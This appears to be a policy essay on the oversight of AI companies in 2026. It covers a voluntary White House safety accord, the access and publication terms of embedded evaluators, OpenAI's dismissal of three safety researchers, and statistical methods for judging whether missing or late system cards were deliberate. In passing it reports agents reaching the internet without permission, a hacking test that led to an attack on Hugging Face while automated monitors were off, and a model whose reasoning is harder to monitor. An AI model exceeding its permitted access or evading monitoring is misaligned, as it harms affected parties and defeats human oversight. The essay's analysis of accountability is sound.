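In 2022, outsiders attacked early versions of GPT-4 to find flaws in the model. The accord's evaluator would instead examine the company for flaws, for instance by checking whether its monitors cover its most dangerous tests. California's SB 53 doesn't require any similar evaluation.

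Unlike SB 53, the accord is not a law. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same phrase. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, by contrast sounded as if the work were finished.

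Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection. He told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," and praised the companies for policing themselves.

The accord also does little to inform the public. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, so a company could carry out all four layers without anyone outside learning what the auditor found. In 2023 the companies had at least promised to publish reports on their new models.

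A promise that is only morally binding can still have legal consequences. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI partly over assurances about its safeguards that he considers false. He could try to use the same law against a company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor. That risk gives the signatories a reason to be careful about what they claim, but no reason to choose a demanding auditor.

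### What evaluators may see and publish

Koch notes that on 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had such access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

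| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Embedded, each within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently |
| Limits on a report | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

Anthropic's terms look better for the public, mainly because of the access they give evaluators. An evaluator with employee-like access may find a problem that nobody thought to show them. An agreed scope can work well for a technical question, but it also lets a company steer evaluators away from awkward questions. For example, the scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded OpenAI's own response to the attack.

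OpenAI's arrangement benefits from the different skills of four organisations. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's right to redact confidential information could be very broad, since nearly everything a company has not published is confidential. It matters a lot whether the evaluators can tell readers when they disagree with a redaction. METR's investigators could do so in August, which made their report much easier to trust.

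A company that can only ask for a report to be delayed has less power than one that can require it, but an evaluator that hopes to keep its access has an incentive to agree. Some delays are sensible. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar limit would suit AI evaluations. Without a limit, a company that cannot veto a report could still delay it until people have lost interest.

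Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. Examiners work for the government, so a bank cannot make them leave, but Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably end the arrangement. However, METR can publish its findings, while American bank examiners normally keep theirs secret.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI's spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the company's trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Journal's sources alleged that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing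 confidential company information*.

A week later the researchers published a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they worked with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also described on social media what the company had told them. Their statements are the only source for the third column of the table.

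| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; METR's technical contact | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Mikita Balesni | Testing models for misalignment; seeking agreement between companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
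| Jasmine Wang | Managing safety programmes | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI replied on X on 9 October that it had "parted ways" with the three after a "thorough investigation" found that they had violated "clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

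Some of the facts are undisputed. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers at about the same time, and its stated reason was how they handled information, not the quality of their research. Nobody seems to dispute that Korbak was METR's contact or that Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says its rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues disagree, writing that the investigation was "without precedent" and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Both may be right, because a company can have a clear rule against sharing confidential information but no clear rule about what an employee may tell an investigator it has invited to examine such information.

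Balesni and OpenAI also disagree about whether his work was authorised. Balesni says that he discussed it with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the three researchers acted outside company procedures, unless the procedures required formal approval and he had only informal support. Researchers often rely on a manager's informal approval, even though companies often enforce the written rules once something goes wrong.

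The disagreement about motive may be smaller than it looks. If Korbak told METR more than OpenAI wanted, he and OpenAI could honestly describe the same disclosure as safety work and as a breach of the company's information policy, respectively. OpenAI's denial that the dismissals were about "speaking out" contradicts what Korbak and Balesni say they heard only if talking to an evaluator counts as speaking out.

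Wang, by contrast, says the reason she heard for her dismissal had nothing to do with evaluators. That doesn't fit the Journal's report that all three had allegedly shared information with an outside organisation. It also doesn't fit easily with Balesni's belief that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. The reason she heard may have been a pretext, OpenAI may have had other complaints about her, or three separate cases may have come to look like one because they ended in the same week.

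Neither side has published what information Korbak or Balesni shared, who received it, which rule this broke or whether it did any harm. Korbak says he heard the reason for his dismissal only in conversation. Rumours have spread, including one about a memo meant for the board, which the three researchers say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them. They also deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might use a technique that makes its reasoning harder to monitor. They argue that they had no motive to leak because the article damaged their own work.

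OpenAI has fair reasons for not publishing everything. Employers usually keep personnel matters private, and describing the information in detail could reveal it. But the company could still have given Korbak a written explanation, or asked someone independent to review the case and publish the conclusion.

### The argument from hypocrisy

On 12 October, Fortune, which also published Forlini's news report, ran an opinion piece by Koch and two other advocates. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then punished employees accused of doing so. They say the company polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour, so the White House should not rely on self-policing.

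The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive, although it is embarrassing for the company. A thorough investigation would have started well before Brockman signed the accord, and the people who negotiated with the White House may have had nothing to do with the investigation. More importantly, a company can promise to have an outside evaluator without letting every employee decide what the evaluator sees, just as a bank that welcomes an auditor can still dismiss a clerk who hands over customers' files without permission.

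Their argument is stronger as a criticism of the accord. OpenAI investigated its own employees, judged them under rules that outsiders cannot read, and announced the result. Nothing in the accord would let the public check whether OpenAI did so fairly. OpenAI could have made much the same statements if it had dismissed Korbak for being too candid with METR.

### Are the three whistleblowers?

In ordinary usage, a whistleblower is an insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. Korbak describes something more routine, since the public already knew about the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had asked METR to investigate it, and his job was to help. The word "whistleblower" does not appear in the three researchers' letter.

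The letter itself is closer to whistleblowing. In it, the three researchers warn OpenAI's oversight bodies that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and that the industry doesn't know how to develop unmonitorable models safely. But they sent it after losing their jobs, so OpenAI cannot have dismissed them for it.

The researchers' contact with outsiders was part of their work, but that should not matter legally, because California's general whistleblower law applies whether or not disclosing the information is one of the employee's duties. The main obstacle to protection is who received the information, since neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal law protects a report to an outside evaluator. If Korbak had told METR about a catastrophic danger, that disclosure would probably not have been protected, though it would have been if he had emailed the same words to his manager.

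The researchers' internal conversations may therefore matter. All three are probably among the small group of employees SB 53 covers. If Balesni warned a manager that losing the ability to monitor models created a specific, catastrophic danger, and the warning contributed to his dismissal, he might have a claim. In the letter, however, he describes "coordination and discussion" with senior people about an agreement between companies, which sounds more like policy work than a report of danger.

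The evaluators have even less protection. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover a developer's employees, but not outsiders who are given similar access. If a METR researcher working inside Anthropic reported a violation to the attorney general, Anthropic could probably end that researcher's access without breaking those rules.

Legislators could add recognised evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report. But companies let evaluators in voluntarily, and might admit fewer if anything staff chose to tell them became protected. A safer, narrower rule would bar a company from punishing employees for truthfully answering an evaluator's questions on a subject it had invited the evaluator to investigate. Companies could also write this rule into their agreements with evaluators without waiting for a law.

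### Secrets that evaluators need

OpenAI had good reasons to control what its staff told outsiders. Records of the Hugging Face attack contained stolen credentials and descriptions of flaws that other attackers could use. METR also works inside several competing companies, so a careless remark could reveal one company's methods to another.

Balesni's work was even more delicate. He was trying to get companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, because a new design could make a model more capable but leave developers unable to read its reasoning. Negotiating such a commitment is hard without revealing something about what one's own company plans to build, which is among its most valuable secrets. He says that he removed sensitive details, but he and OpenAI may have differed on which details were sensitive.

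OpenAI also had reasons that had less to do with safety. By the end of September it faced California's investigation and, as Duball notes, a class action over the attack. Anything its employees wrote to METR could become evidence in court. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported, based on internal emails, that executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the attack. The company was also reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion, according to Basu. A company in this position would probably tighten its rules on information even if it had nothing to hide.

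We can't tell from this whether OpenAI treated the three fairly, but it suggests that clear written rules would have served both sides. If staff had to record what they gave METR and who had approved it, either side could have used those records to show whether Korbak broke the rules.

### Fear among the staff who remain

Korbak and colleagues worry most about the people who still work at OpenAI. They write that former colleagues have become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts in ways that were normal until that week. Wang adds that the three were not the first to leave under suspicious circumstances. OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive in January, and the two sides gave incompatible reasons for that dismissal too.

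The evidence for this fear is thin, since it comes mainly from the three dismissed researchers, who have a grievance and no longer work at OpenAI. The reasoning is persuasive, though. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for sending a particular kind of file to METR, the other researchers would stop sending such files. When nobody knows what the offence was, a cautious researcher avoids anything that might have been the offence and answers METR's questions as briefly as possible. Evaluators would then learn less, even if they kept their offices, contracts and right to publish.

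The fear has not silenced everyone. In late November, more than two dozen sources described internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic to Axios. The dismissals may have had little effect, or people who no longer felt safe talking to evaluators may have talked to journalists instead. The second possibility should alarm OpenAI, because it can redact secrets from an assessor's report but not from a news story.

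The three could at least publish their letter. Under the exit agreements OpenAI used in early 2024, criticizing the company like this might have cost them equity they had already earned. Former employees can now speak more freely, but that does little to help someone who wants to keep their job.

### What changed afterwards

The first of the letter's three closing recommendations is that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. The November agreements address the most serious part of that concern, since METR is one of the four assessors. Another is Apollo Research, which Balesni helped to found before he joined OpenAI. So the company did not break with the organisations closest to the people it had dismissed. But Altman had endorsed employee-like access in September, and access limited to an agreed scope may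 be considerably narrower.

The second recommendation is that, as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they avoid developments that make frontier models harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models. Two days later, according to Koch, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's own documents disclose that Astra is harder to monitor, but the company did not treat this as a reason to hold it back.

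The third recommendation is that OpenAI reaffirm its open culture and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI does not appear to have published such rules by early December. This would have been the easiest of the three recommendations to follow, and the most useful to employees unsure what they may tell an assessor working in the same building.

None of the three researchers appears to have brought a legal claim. They still have time, because California generally allows at least a year to file a retaliation complaint. A lawsuit could make public the policies and messages that neither side has published, although a private settlement would keep them secret. The assessors could provide other evidence much sooner by reporting whether OpenAI's staff still answer their questions freely.

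## Testing whether a delay or omission is deliberate

Critics of AI companies often call a missing system card or a late incident report deliberate. The companies usually reply that they needed more time or had good reason to wait. Outsiders rarely see the internal messages that could settle the argument, but they can narrow the possible explanations by recording dates and comparing what a company published with what it knew at the time.

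### What "deliberate" means

A delay or omission is deliberate if someone with the authority to disclose the information knew it, could have disclosed it and chose not to.

A delay or omission is deliberate only if someone who could speak for the company knew the information and was able to disclose it. In late May 2026, one OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If nobody who could speak for the company heard about this, OpenAI's silence in May was a failure of internal communication, which may be just as harmful as a deliberate omission but isn't one. Even someone who knows about a test can't publish its results while it is still running.

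The hardest part to establish is that a company chose to delay or omit a report, because people forget things in the rush of a launch. Forgetting is a less plausible explanation once a journalist has asked about the report. Fortune's questions to Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro and to xAI about Grok 4 help establish a date by which somebody at each company knew that a report was missing, although a press officer may not have had the authority to publish one.

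None of this establishes a motive. OpenAI deliberately withheld the full version of GPT-2 and explained why. A deliberate delay can be responsible, such as when a company keeps quiet about a software flaw until it is fixed. If a company never assigned anyone to write the report, the delay can be inexcusable even though it was accidental.

A company can also avoid learning about a problem. OpenAI did not run its automated monitors on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a manager had left them off to avoid finding problems, that decision would have been deliberate, but the company could not have withheld alerts it never received. A fair record would list such a decision separately from withheld information.

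### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Which facts are missing | Which reports are late | What else the dates should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | Whatever takes longest to test or write up, good or bad | Those for rushed launches | Tests end close to the release or after it |
| Openly reasoned caution | A stated category, such as details that would help an attacker | Those about dangers that still exist | The company gives its reason at the time and publishes once the danger has passed |
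| Commercial secrecy | Facts useful to rivals, such as model size and training methods | Few, because secrets tend to stay secret | The same gaps in every report |
| Hiding bad news | Unflattering results, while similar flattering ones appear | Those for models with the worst results | Tests end, and executives see the results, well before the report |

Only the last explanation predicts that disclosure depends on how a result turned out. The best evidence for it would be two results from the same kind of test, one reassuring and one alarming, where the company published only the reassuring one. A company worried about commercial secrets would have much the same reason to withhold both.

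The predictions overlap for a model that crosses a new risk threshold. Such a model needs more tests, more safeguards and a more careful report, so overworked staff could easily finish the report late even if nobody had anything to hide. Motives can also combine, since an executive with a real security reason for waiting may also welcome the delay for other reasons.

A company's own explanation for a delay or omission is weak evidence of whether it was deliberate. GovAI had to rely heavily on such explanations when it classified delays to European releases. An explanation deserves more weight if the company gave it before anyone complained, because it had less need of an excuse then.

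### How much to read into silence

Economists have a theory of when outsiders should treat silence as bad news, which goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose every model has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and a company can prove its score at no cost. If every company kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average score of 50, so every company above 50 would do better to publish. Outsiders would then assume that the remaining silent companies averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a company with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and in theory it makes disclosure laws unnecessary.

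Companies withhold information far more often than this. Dye (1985) set out to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. He calls information proprietary if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings, and firms have an obvious commercial reason to keep such information secret. But managers are also reluctant to release information that would affect only the share price.

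Dye's explanation is that outsiders cannot be sure the managers have the information at all. A company with a bad result can therefore stay silent and look like one with no result to disclose. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, adds that whether this works depends on how likely outsiders think it is that the company has something to disclose.

For the same invented safety scores, let *q* be the chance that a company never ran the test. Outsiders assume a silent company has the average score of all silent companies, tested and untested. A company that has a score publishes it only if the score is higher than that average. The cut-off, at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, is 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

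| Chance that a company ran the test | It stays silent if its score is below | Share of silent companies that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

Evidence that a company ran a test changes what outsiders should infer from a missing result. If only half of companies run a test, most of those that report no result have nothing to hide, but if nearly all run it, nearly all of the silent ones have something to hide. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, which made the missing results look worse. OpenAI tests its Pro models separately only in some cases, so its silence about GPT-5.2 Pro may mean that it had no separate results.

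The calculation assumes that companies lose nothing by disclosing results. If publishing a good result would help a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer, some companies with good results will keep quiet too. More of the silent companies would then be hiding a score than the table shows, but the hidden scores would be better on average. A company's silence is also harder to interpret if it habitually withholds good results.

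People are not very good at drawing inferences from non-disclosure. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got feedback over repeated rounds.

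Customers of AI companies seldom get such feedback. When xAI published the Grok 4 card, up to 42 days after the launch, probably few people revised what they had assumed in July. An article on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A public record of dates would be one way to do this.

### Designing the record

The record should cover every release and incident, whether or not anybody complained. A list of scandals cannot show that a company reports bad news later than good news, because it leaves out the good news.

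A model's "release" can mean several different dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a study of when to release dangerous models, recommends recording four: the announcement, the day people can use the model on the company's servers, the day they can download its weights, and the day a particular group can put it to use. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let people use it online at once. It published the weights 11 days later but recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run them, so many people who could download the model could not run it themselves. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced each model.

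Commey's dates show when other people got a model. To test for concealment, researchers also need to know when the company learned things and when it reported them. For each release they should record:

- the first internal use of the model
- the end of each safety test, and the day someone with authority saw the result
- the first access for any customer, including previews, and the general release
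- the first public report, with an archived copy of that version and every later one
- any reporting date the company promised in advance
- the reason it gave for a delay, and when it gave it
- results of the same tests from another source

For an incident, the dates would be when it began, when an employee first noticed it, when the company understood it, and when the company told the people affected and then the public.

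Researchers should define "late" and "new risk threshold" before collecting data. Otherwise they can try several definitions and keep the one that makes a company look guilty. It would also help if one person recorded the dates and another judged the test results, without seeing each other's work.

Promised dates are particularly useful. Listed companies often announce in advance when they will publish their earnings, and sometimes postpone. *More On The Bad News Delay*, by Swedroe, summarises research which found that companies that postponed tended to report disappointing earnings. Their shares lost 1.77% between two days after the change of date and the day after the results. Companies that brought the date forward were more likely to have good news. AI companies rarely promise a date. In 2025 Google called its Gemini report "forthcoming", and in July 2026 OpenAI promised a technical report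 on the Hugging Face attack without saying when it would be published.

Results from another source are the hardest item on the list to obtain. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time.

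A gap of that size is therefore no sign of dishonesty. Testers use different prompts and settings, and 96.5% of the results that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. A result that the company left out but someone else obtained is more informative than a small difference in scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has released 12 models and published the system cards for four of them late. Three of those four models (75%) had crossed a new risk threshold, compared with two of the eight (25%) whose cards were on time. That difference looks suspicious.

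Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this lopsided. Five of the 12 models crossed a threshold, and there are 495 ways to pick four late cards out of 12. Exactly three of the late cards belong to those five models in 70 of these selections, and all four late cards do in another five selections. The probability is therefore 75/495, or about 0.15. The test is one-sided because it counts only patterns in which the models that crossed a threshold have more than their share of the late cards.

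Researchers often treat a probability below 0.05 as evidence of a real association, so 0.15 doesn't meet that standard. That doesn't clear the company, because 12 releases are too few to detect much. With these totals, the result would have met the standard only if all four late cards concerned newly dangerous models, which has a probability of about 0.01.

If every count doubles, eight of 24 releases have late cards. Six of those eight models crossed a threshold, compared with four of the other 16. The percentages stay the same, but only 20,835 of the 735,471 possible selections of eight models include at least six that crossed a threshold, so the probability drops to about 0.03.

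Both figures are calculated on the assumption that lateness is unrelated to danger, so neither is the probability that the company is innocent. That assumption can easily be false for an honest company, because dangerous models take longer to test. A low probability would make coincidence less plausible, but haste or caution could still explain the lateness.

The calculation also treats each release as independent. If a single staff shortage delayed three cards in a row, that should count as one delay, not three. If researchers examined 20 honest companies with records like the larger one, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one would look this bad by luck.

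More dates would do more than a lower probability to show whether a delay was deliberate. Suppose that for one of the late cards, the company finished its tests on 3 March, its chief executive saw the results on 5 March, the model came out on 10 March and the card followed on 31 March. The card was published 21 days after the model and 26 days after the chief executive saw the results. Unfinished testing can't explain that delay, though slow writing might. If the tests had instead ended on 25 March, the company would have released the model before it had finished testing it, which is a serious failing but different from holding back finished results.

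An email from the chief executive asking staff to hold the finished card until after the launch would show that the delay was deliberate. It might not reveal the motive unless the chief executive also gave a reason.

### Antidepressant trials

Medical researchers have used a regulator's records to find out what drug companies left unpublished. In the United States, companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved, and specify its methods in advance. They then send the agency the results and raw data, and can also publish the results in journals, where doctors read them.

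Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the results submitted to the FDA with those published in journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. If they couldn't find a trial in the medical literature, they sent the manufacturer a certified letter before counting it as unpublished.

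| The FDA's verdict | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable (12 trials) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24 trials) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 94% of those published appeared positive. The FDA considered 51% of all 74 positive. The trials it considered positive were about 12 times as likely as the others to be published in a way that agreed with its verdict. The drugs worked better than placebos, but the published trials made their effect look 32% larger than the full set of trials did.

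The 11 misleading articles each reported a trial that had failed on the main outcome chosen in advance, and presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine left out the failed outcome entirely. Trial size does not explain which trials went unpublished, since the typical published trial had 153 patients and the typical unpublished one had 146.

Although the pattern was very clear, Turner and colleagues wrote that they could not determine its cause. The companies and researchers may not have submitted the negative trials, or journal editors may have rejected them. AI developers publish their own system cards without going through a journal editor, so a similar pattern there would be much stronger evidence that the company was responsible, although it wouldn't show who made the decision or why.

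In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journal articles agreed with the FDA on all 15 positive trials and on seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the new study's count). After the older drugs and before the newer ones, new rules began requiring companies to register trials publicly and report the results.

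The rules probably explain some of the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and there were only four drugs. Five of the eight negative trials that journals misreported or omitted tested one drug, vilazodone, and none of those five was published. An industry-wide average can hide one company's conduct in the same way, so a record of AI disclosures should give results for each developer.

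### Bad news from company managers

Accounting researchers have studied whether managers delay bad news, but they have no equivalent of the FDA's files. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) used share prices instead. If managers let good news out right away but hold bad news back until too much has built up, investors will already know most of the good news when the company formally announces it, and the bad news will surprise them more. Share prices should then fall further after bad announcements than they rise after good ones. They found this pattern and concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

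*Do managers really disclose bad news early?* (Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis in Japan and found the opposite. American managers can choose whether to publish earnings forecasts, but the Tokyo Stock Exchange expects nearly every listed company to publish them. Companies must also announce a revision if they expect sales to change by at least 10% or earnings by at least 30%.

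The Japanese study covered 18,053 revisions between 2009 and 2022. Over the five days around the announcement, share prices rose an average of 3.8% relative to the market when the news was good and fell 2.6% when it was bad. Iwasaki and colleagues take the smaller reaction to bad news as evidence that Japanese managers disclose it early, because investors can more easily notice when managers are withholding something.

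If that is right, fixed reporting thresholds make a difference, which is encouraging for laws that set deadlines for AI incident reports. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and a price movement is a very indirect measure of when a manager knew something. Investors may react more strongly to bad news for reasons unrelated to delay. The American results also depend on which companies chose to publish forecasts.

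*Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (Kim and three co-authors, 2019) used unusually heavy betting against a company's shares as a sign that its managers knew bad news they hadn't disclosed. Companies with more of these bets against them disclosed less bad news. The tendency was weaker where the company faced a greater risk of lawsuits and stronger where managers had more reason to prop up the share price. This supports the idea that managers respond to incentives, but investors can bet against a company for bad reasons, so the bets are an imperfect sign of what managers knew.

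Turner and colleagues could identify each missing trial and state its result, which no study of share prices can do for withheld news. They also noted that none of the many statistical tests for selective reporting that use only published results could reliably detect it or rule it out. With an independent file, researchers can determine whether a company reported selectively, because the file includes what the company left out.

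Even a regulator's file can be incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another analysis of antidepressants, used FDA reviews obtained through a freedom of information request. The released material lacked the average improvement in patients for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found four of the nine trials on a drug company's website. They therefore had to check the regulator's file for gaps before using it to check other sources.

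### Where an independent file on AI could come from

The European Union's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services already hold part of such a record, but they keep it confidential, so outsiders cannot make the kind of comparison Turner and colleagues made. Officials could make it themselves and publish only the totals, such as how many model reports contained an alarming result that was missing from the public system card.

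An AI company could also abandon a test after a bad early result and leave it out of both reports. The FDA can more easily detect such an omission because drug companies register a trial before they know the result, but neither California nor the EU appears to require AI companies to register each safety test before running it. Companies could address this by giving the regulator a dated list of planned tests. If even the list is sensitive, they could publish a cryptographic hash of it, as Anthropic did for the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

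Court discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, is much better at revealing what individuals knew. Drafts of a system card, launch approvals and messages between executives could show who had a result, when they had it and why they held it back. California's suit against OpenAI may produce documents like these. However, discovery happens only when somebody sues, so it cannot show how often companies conceal things. Judges can also keep documents secret, and a settlement may end the process early.

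Insiders can reveal tests or incidents that nobody outside would know to ask about. Their evidence is strongest when it includes documents, such as the signed papers in the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. An account without documents can still be useful, as Daniel Kokotajlo's second-hand account of Microsoft's tests in India was. But most employees see only part of what happened, and someone who knows a result is missing from a card may not know why.

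### The missing system cards and late incident reports

| Case | Deliberate? | Best explanation so far | Record that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research card, 23 days late | Yes | An openly stated rule about limited releases | When executives saw the test results |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 23 days late | Probably, at least after reporters asked | Haste, or a policy of waiting until the preview ended | When the safety tests ended |
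| GPT-4.1, no card | Yes | An openly stated wish to concentrate on stronger models | Any safety results from before the launch |
| Grok 4 card, up to 42 days late | Probably, at least after reporters asked | Unclear: haste and hiding bad news both fit | When the biology tests ended and the filters went in |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, no cards of their own | Yes | Reliance on tests of the ordinary model | Any separate tests of the Pro versions |
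| OpenAI's statement on the Hugging Face attack, 10 days after it began | Probably not | Failure to detect the attack | Internal messages from 11 to 20 July |
| Other OpenAI agent incidents | Partly | Unclear: caution and hiding bad news both fit | When OpenAI discovered each incident and told the owner |

Most of the omissions of cards were deliberate in the sense defined here, but OpenAI explained its reasons for several of them, which weakens the criticism. Its reasons for GPT-4.1 and the Pro models had more to do with saving effort than with caution, so those omissions are closer to haste than to secrecy.

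The case that a developer hid bad news is strongest for Grok 4. The model did far better than human experts on questions about virus laboratories, which would have been awkward to publish at launch, and xAI gave no reason for the delay. But xAI did eventually publish the result, and its card doesn't show whether the company had it in July. OpenAI had less to hide with deep research, which it rated only "Medium" risk, but it also published late, even though it had finished its main tests before the launch.

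OpenAI's other incidents are harder to judge. In July, the company deliberately gave the public only a vague total. Whether it also held back cases it already knew were serious depends on when it discovered each one, and California's attorney general says the company has refused to provide those dates and other details.

Fisher's test is unsuitable for this table. Nearly every case is here because somebody complained, so there are no punctual reports to compare with the late ones. A proper test of OpenAI, Google or xAI would start from all of the company's releases over several years, including the many that nobody wrote about.
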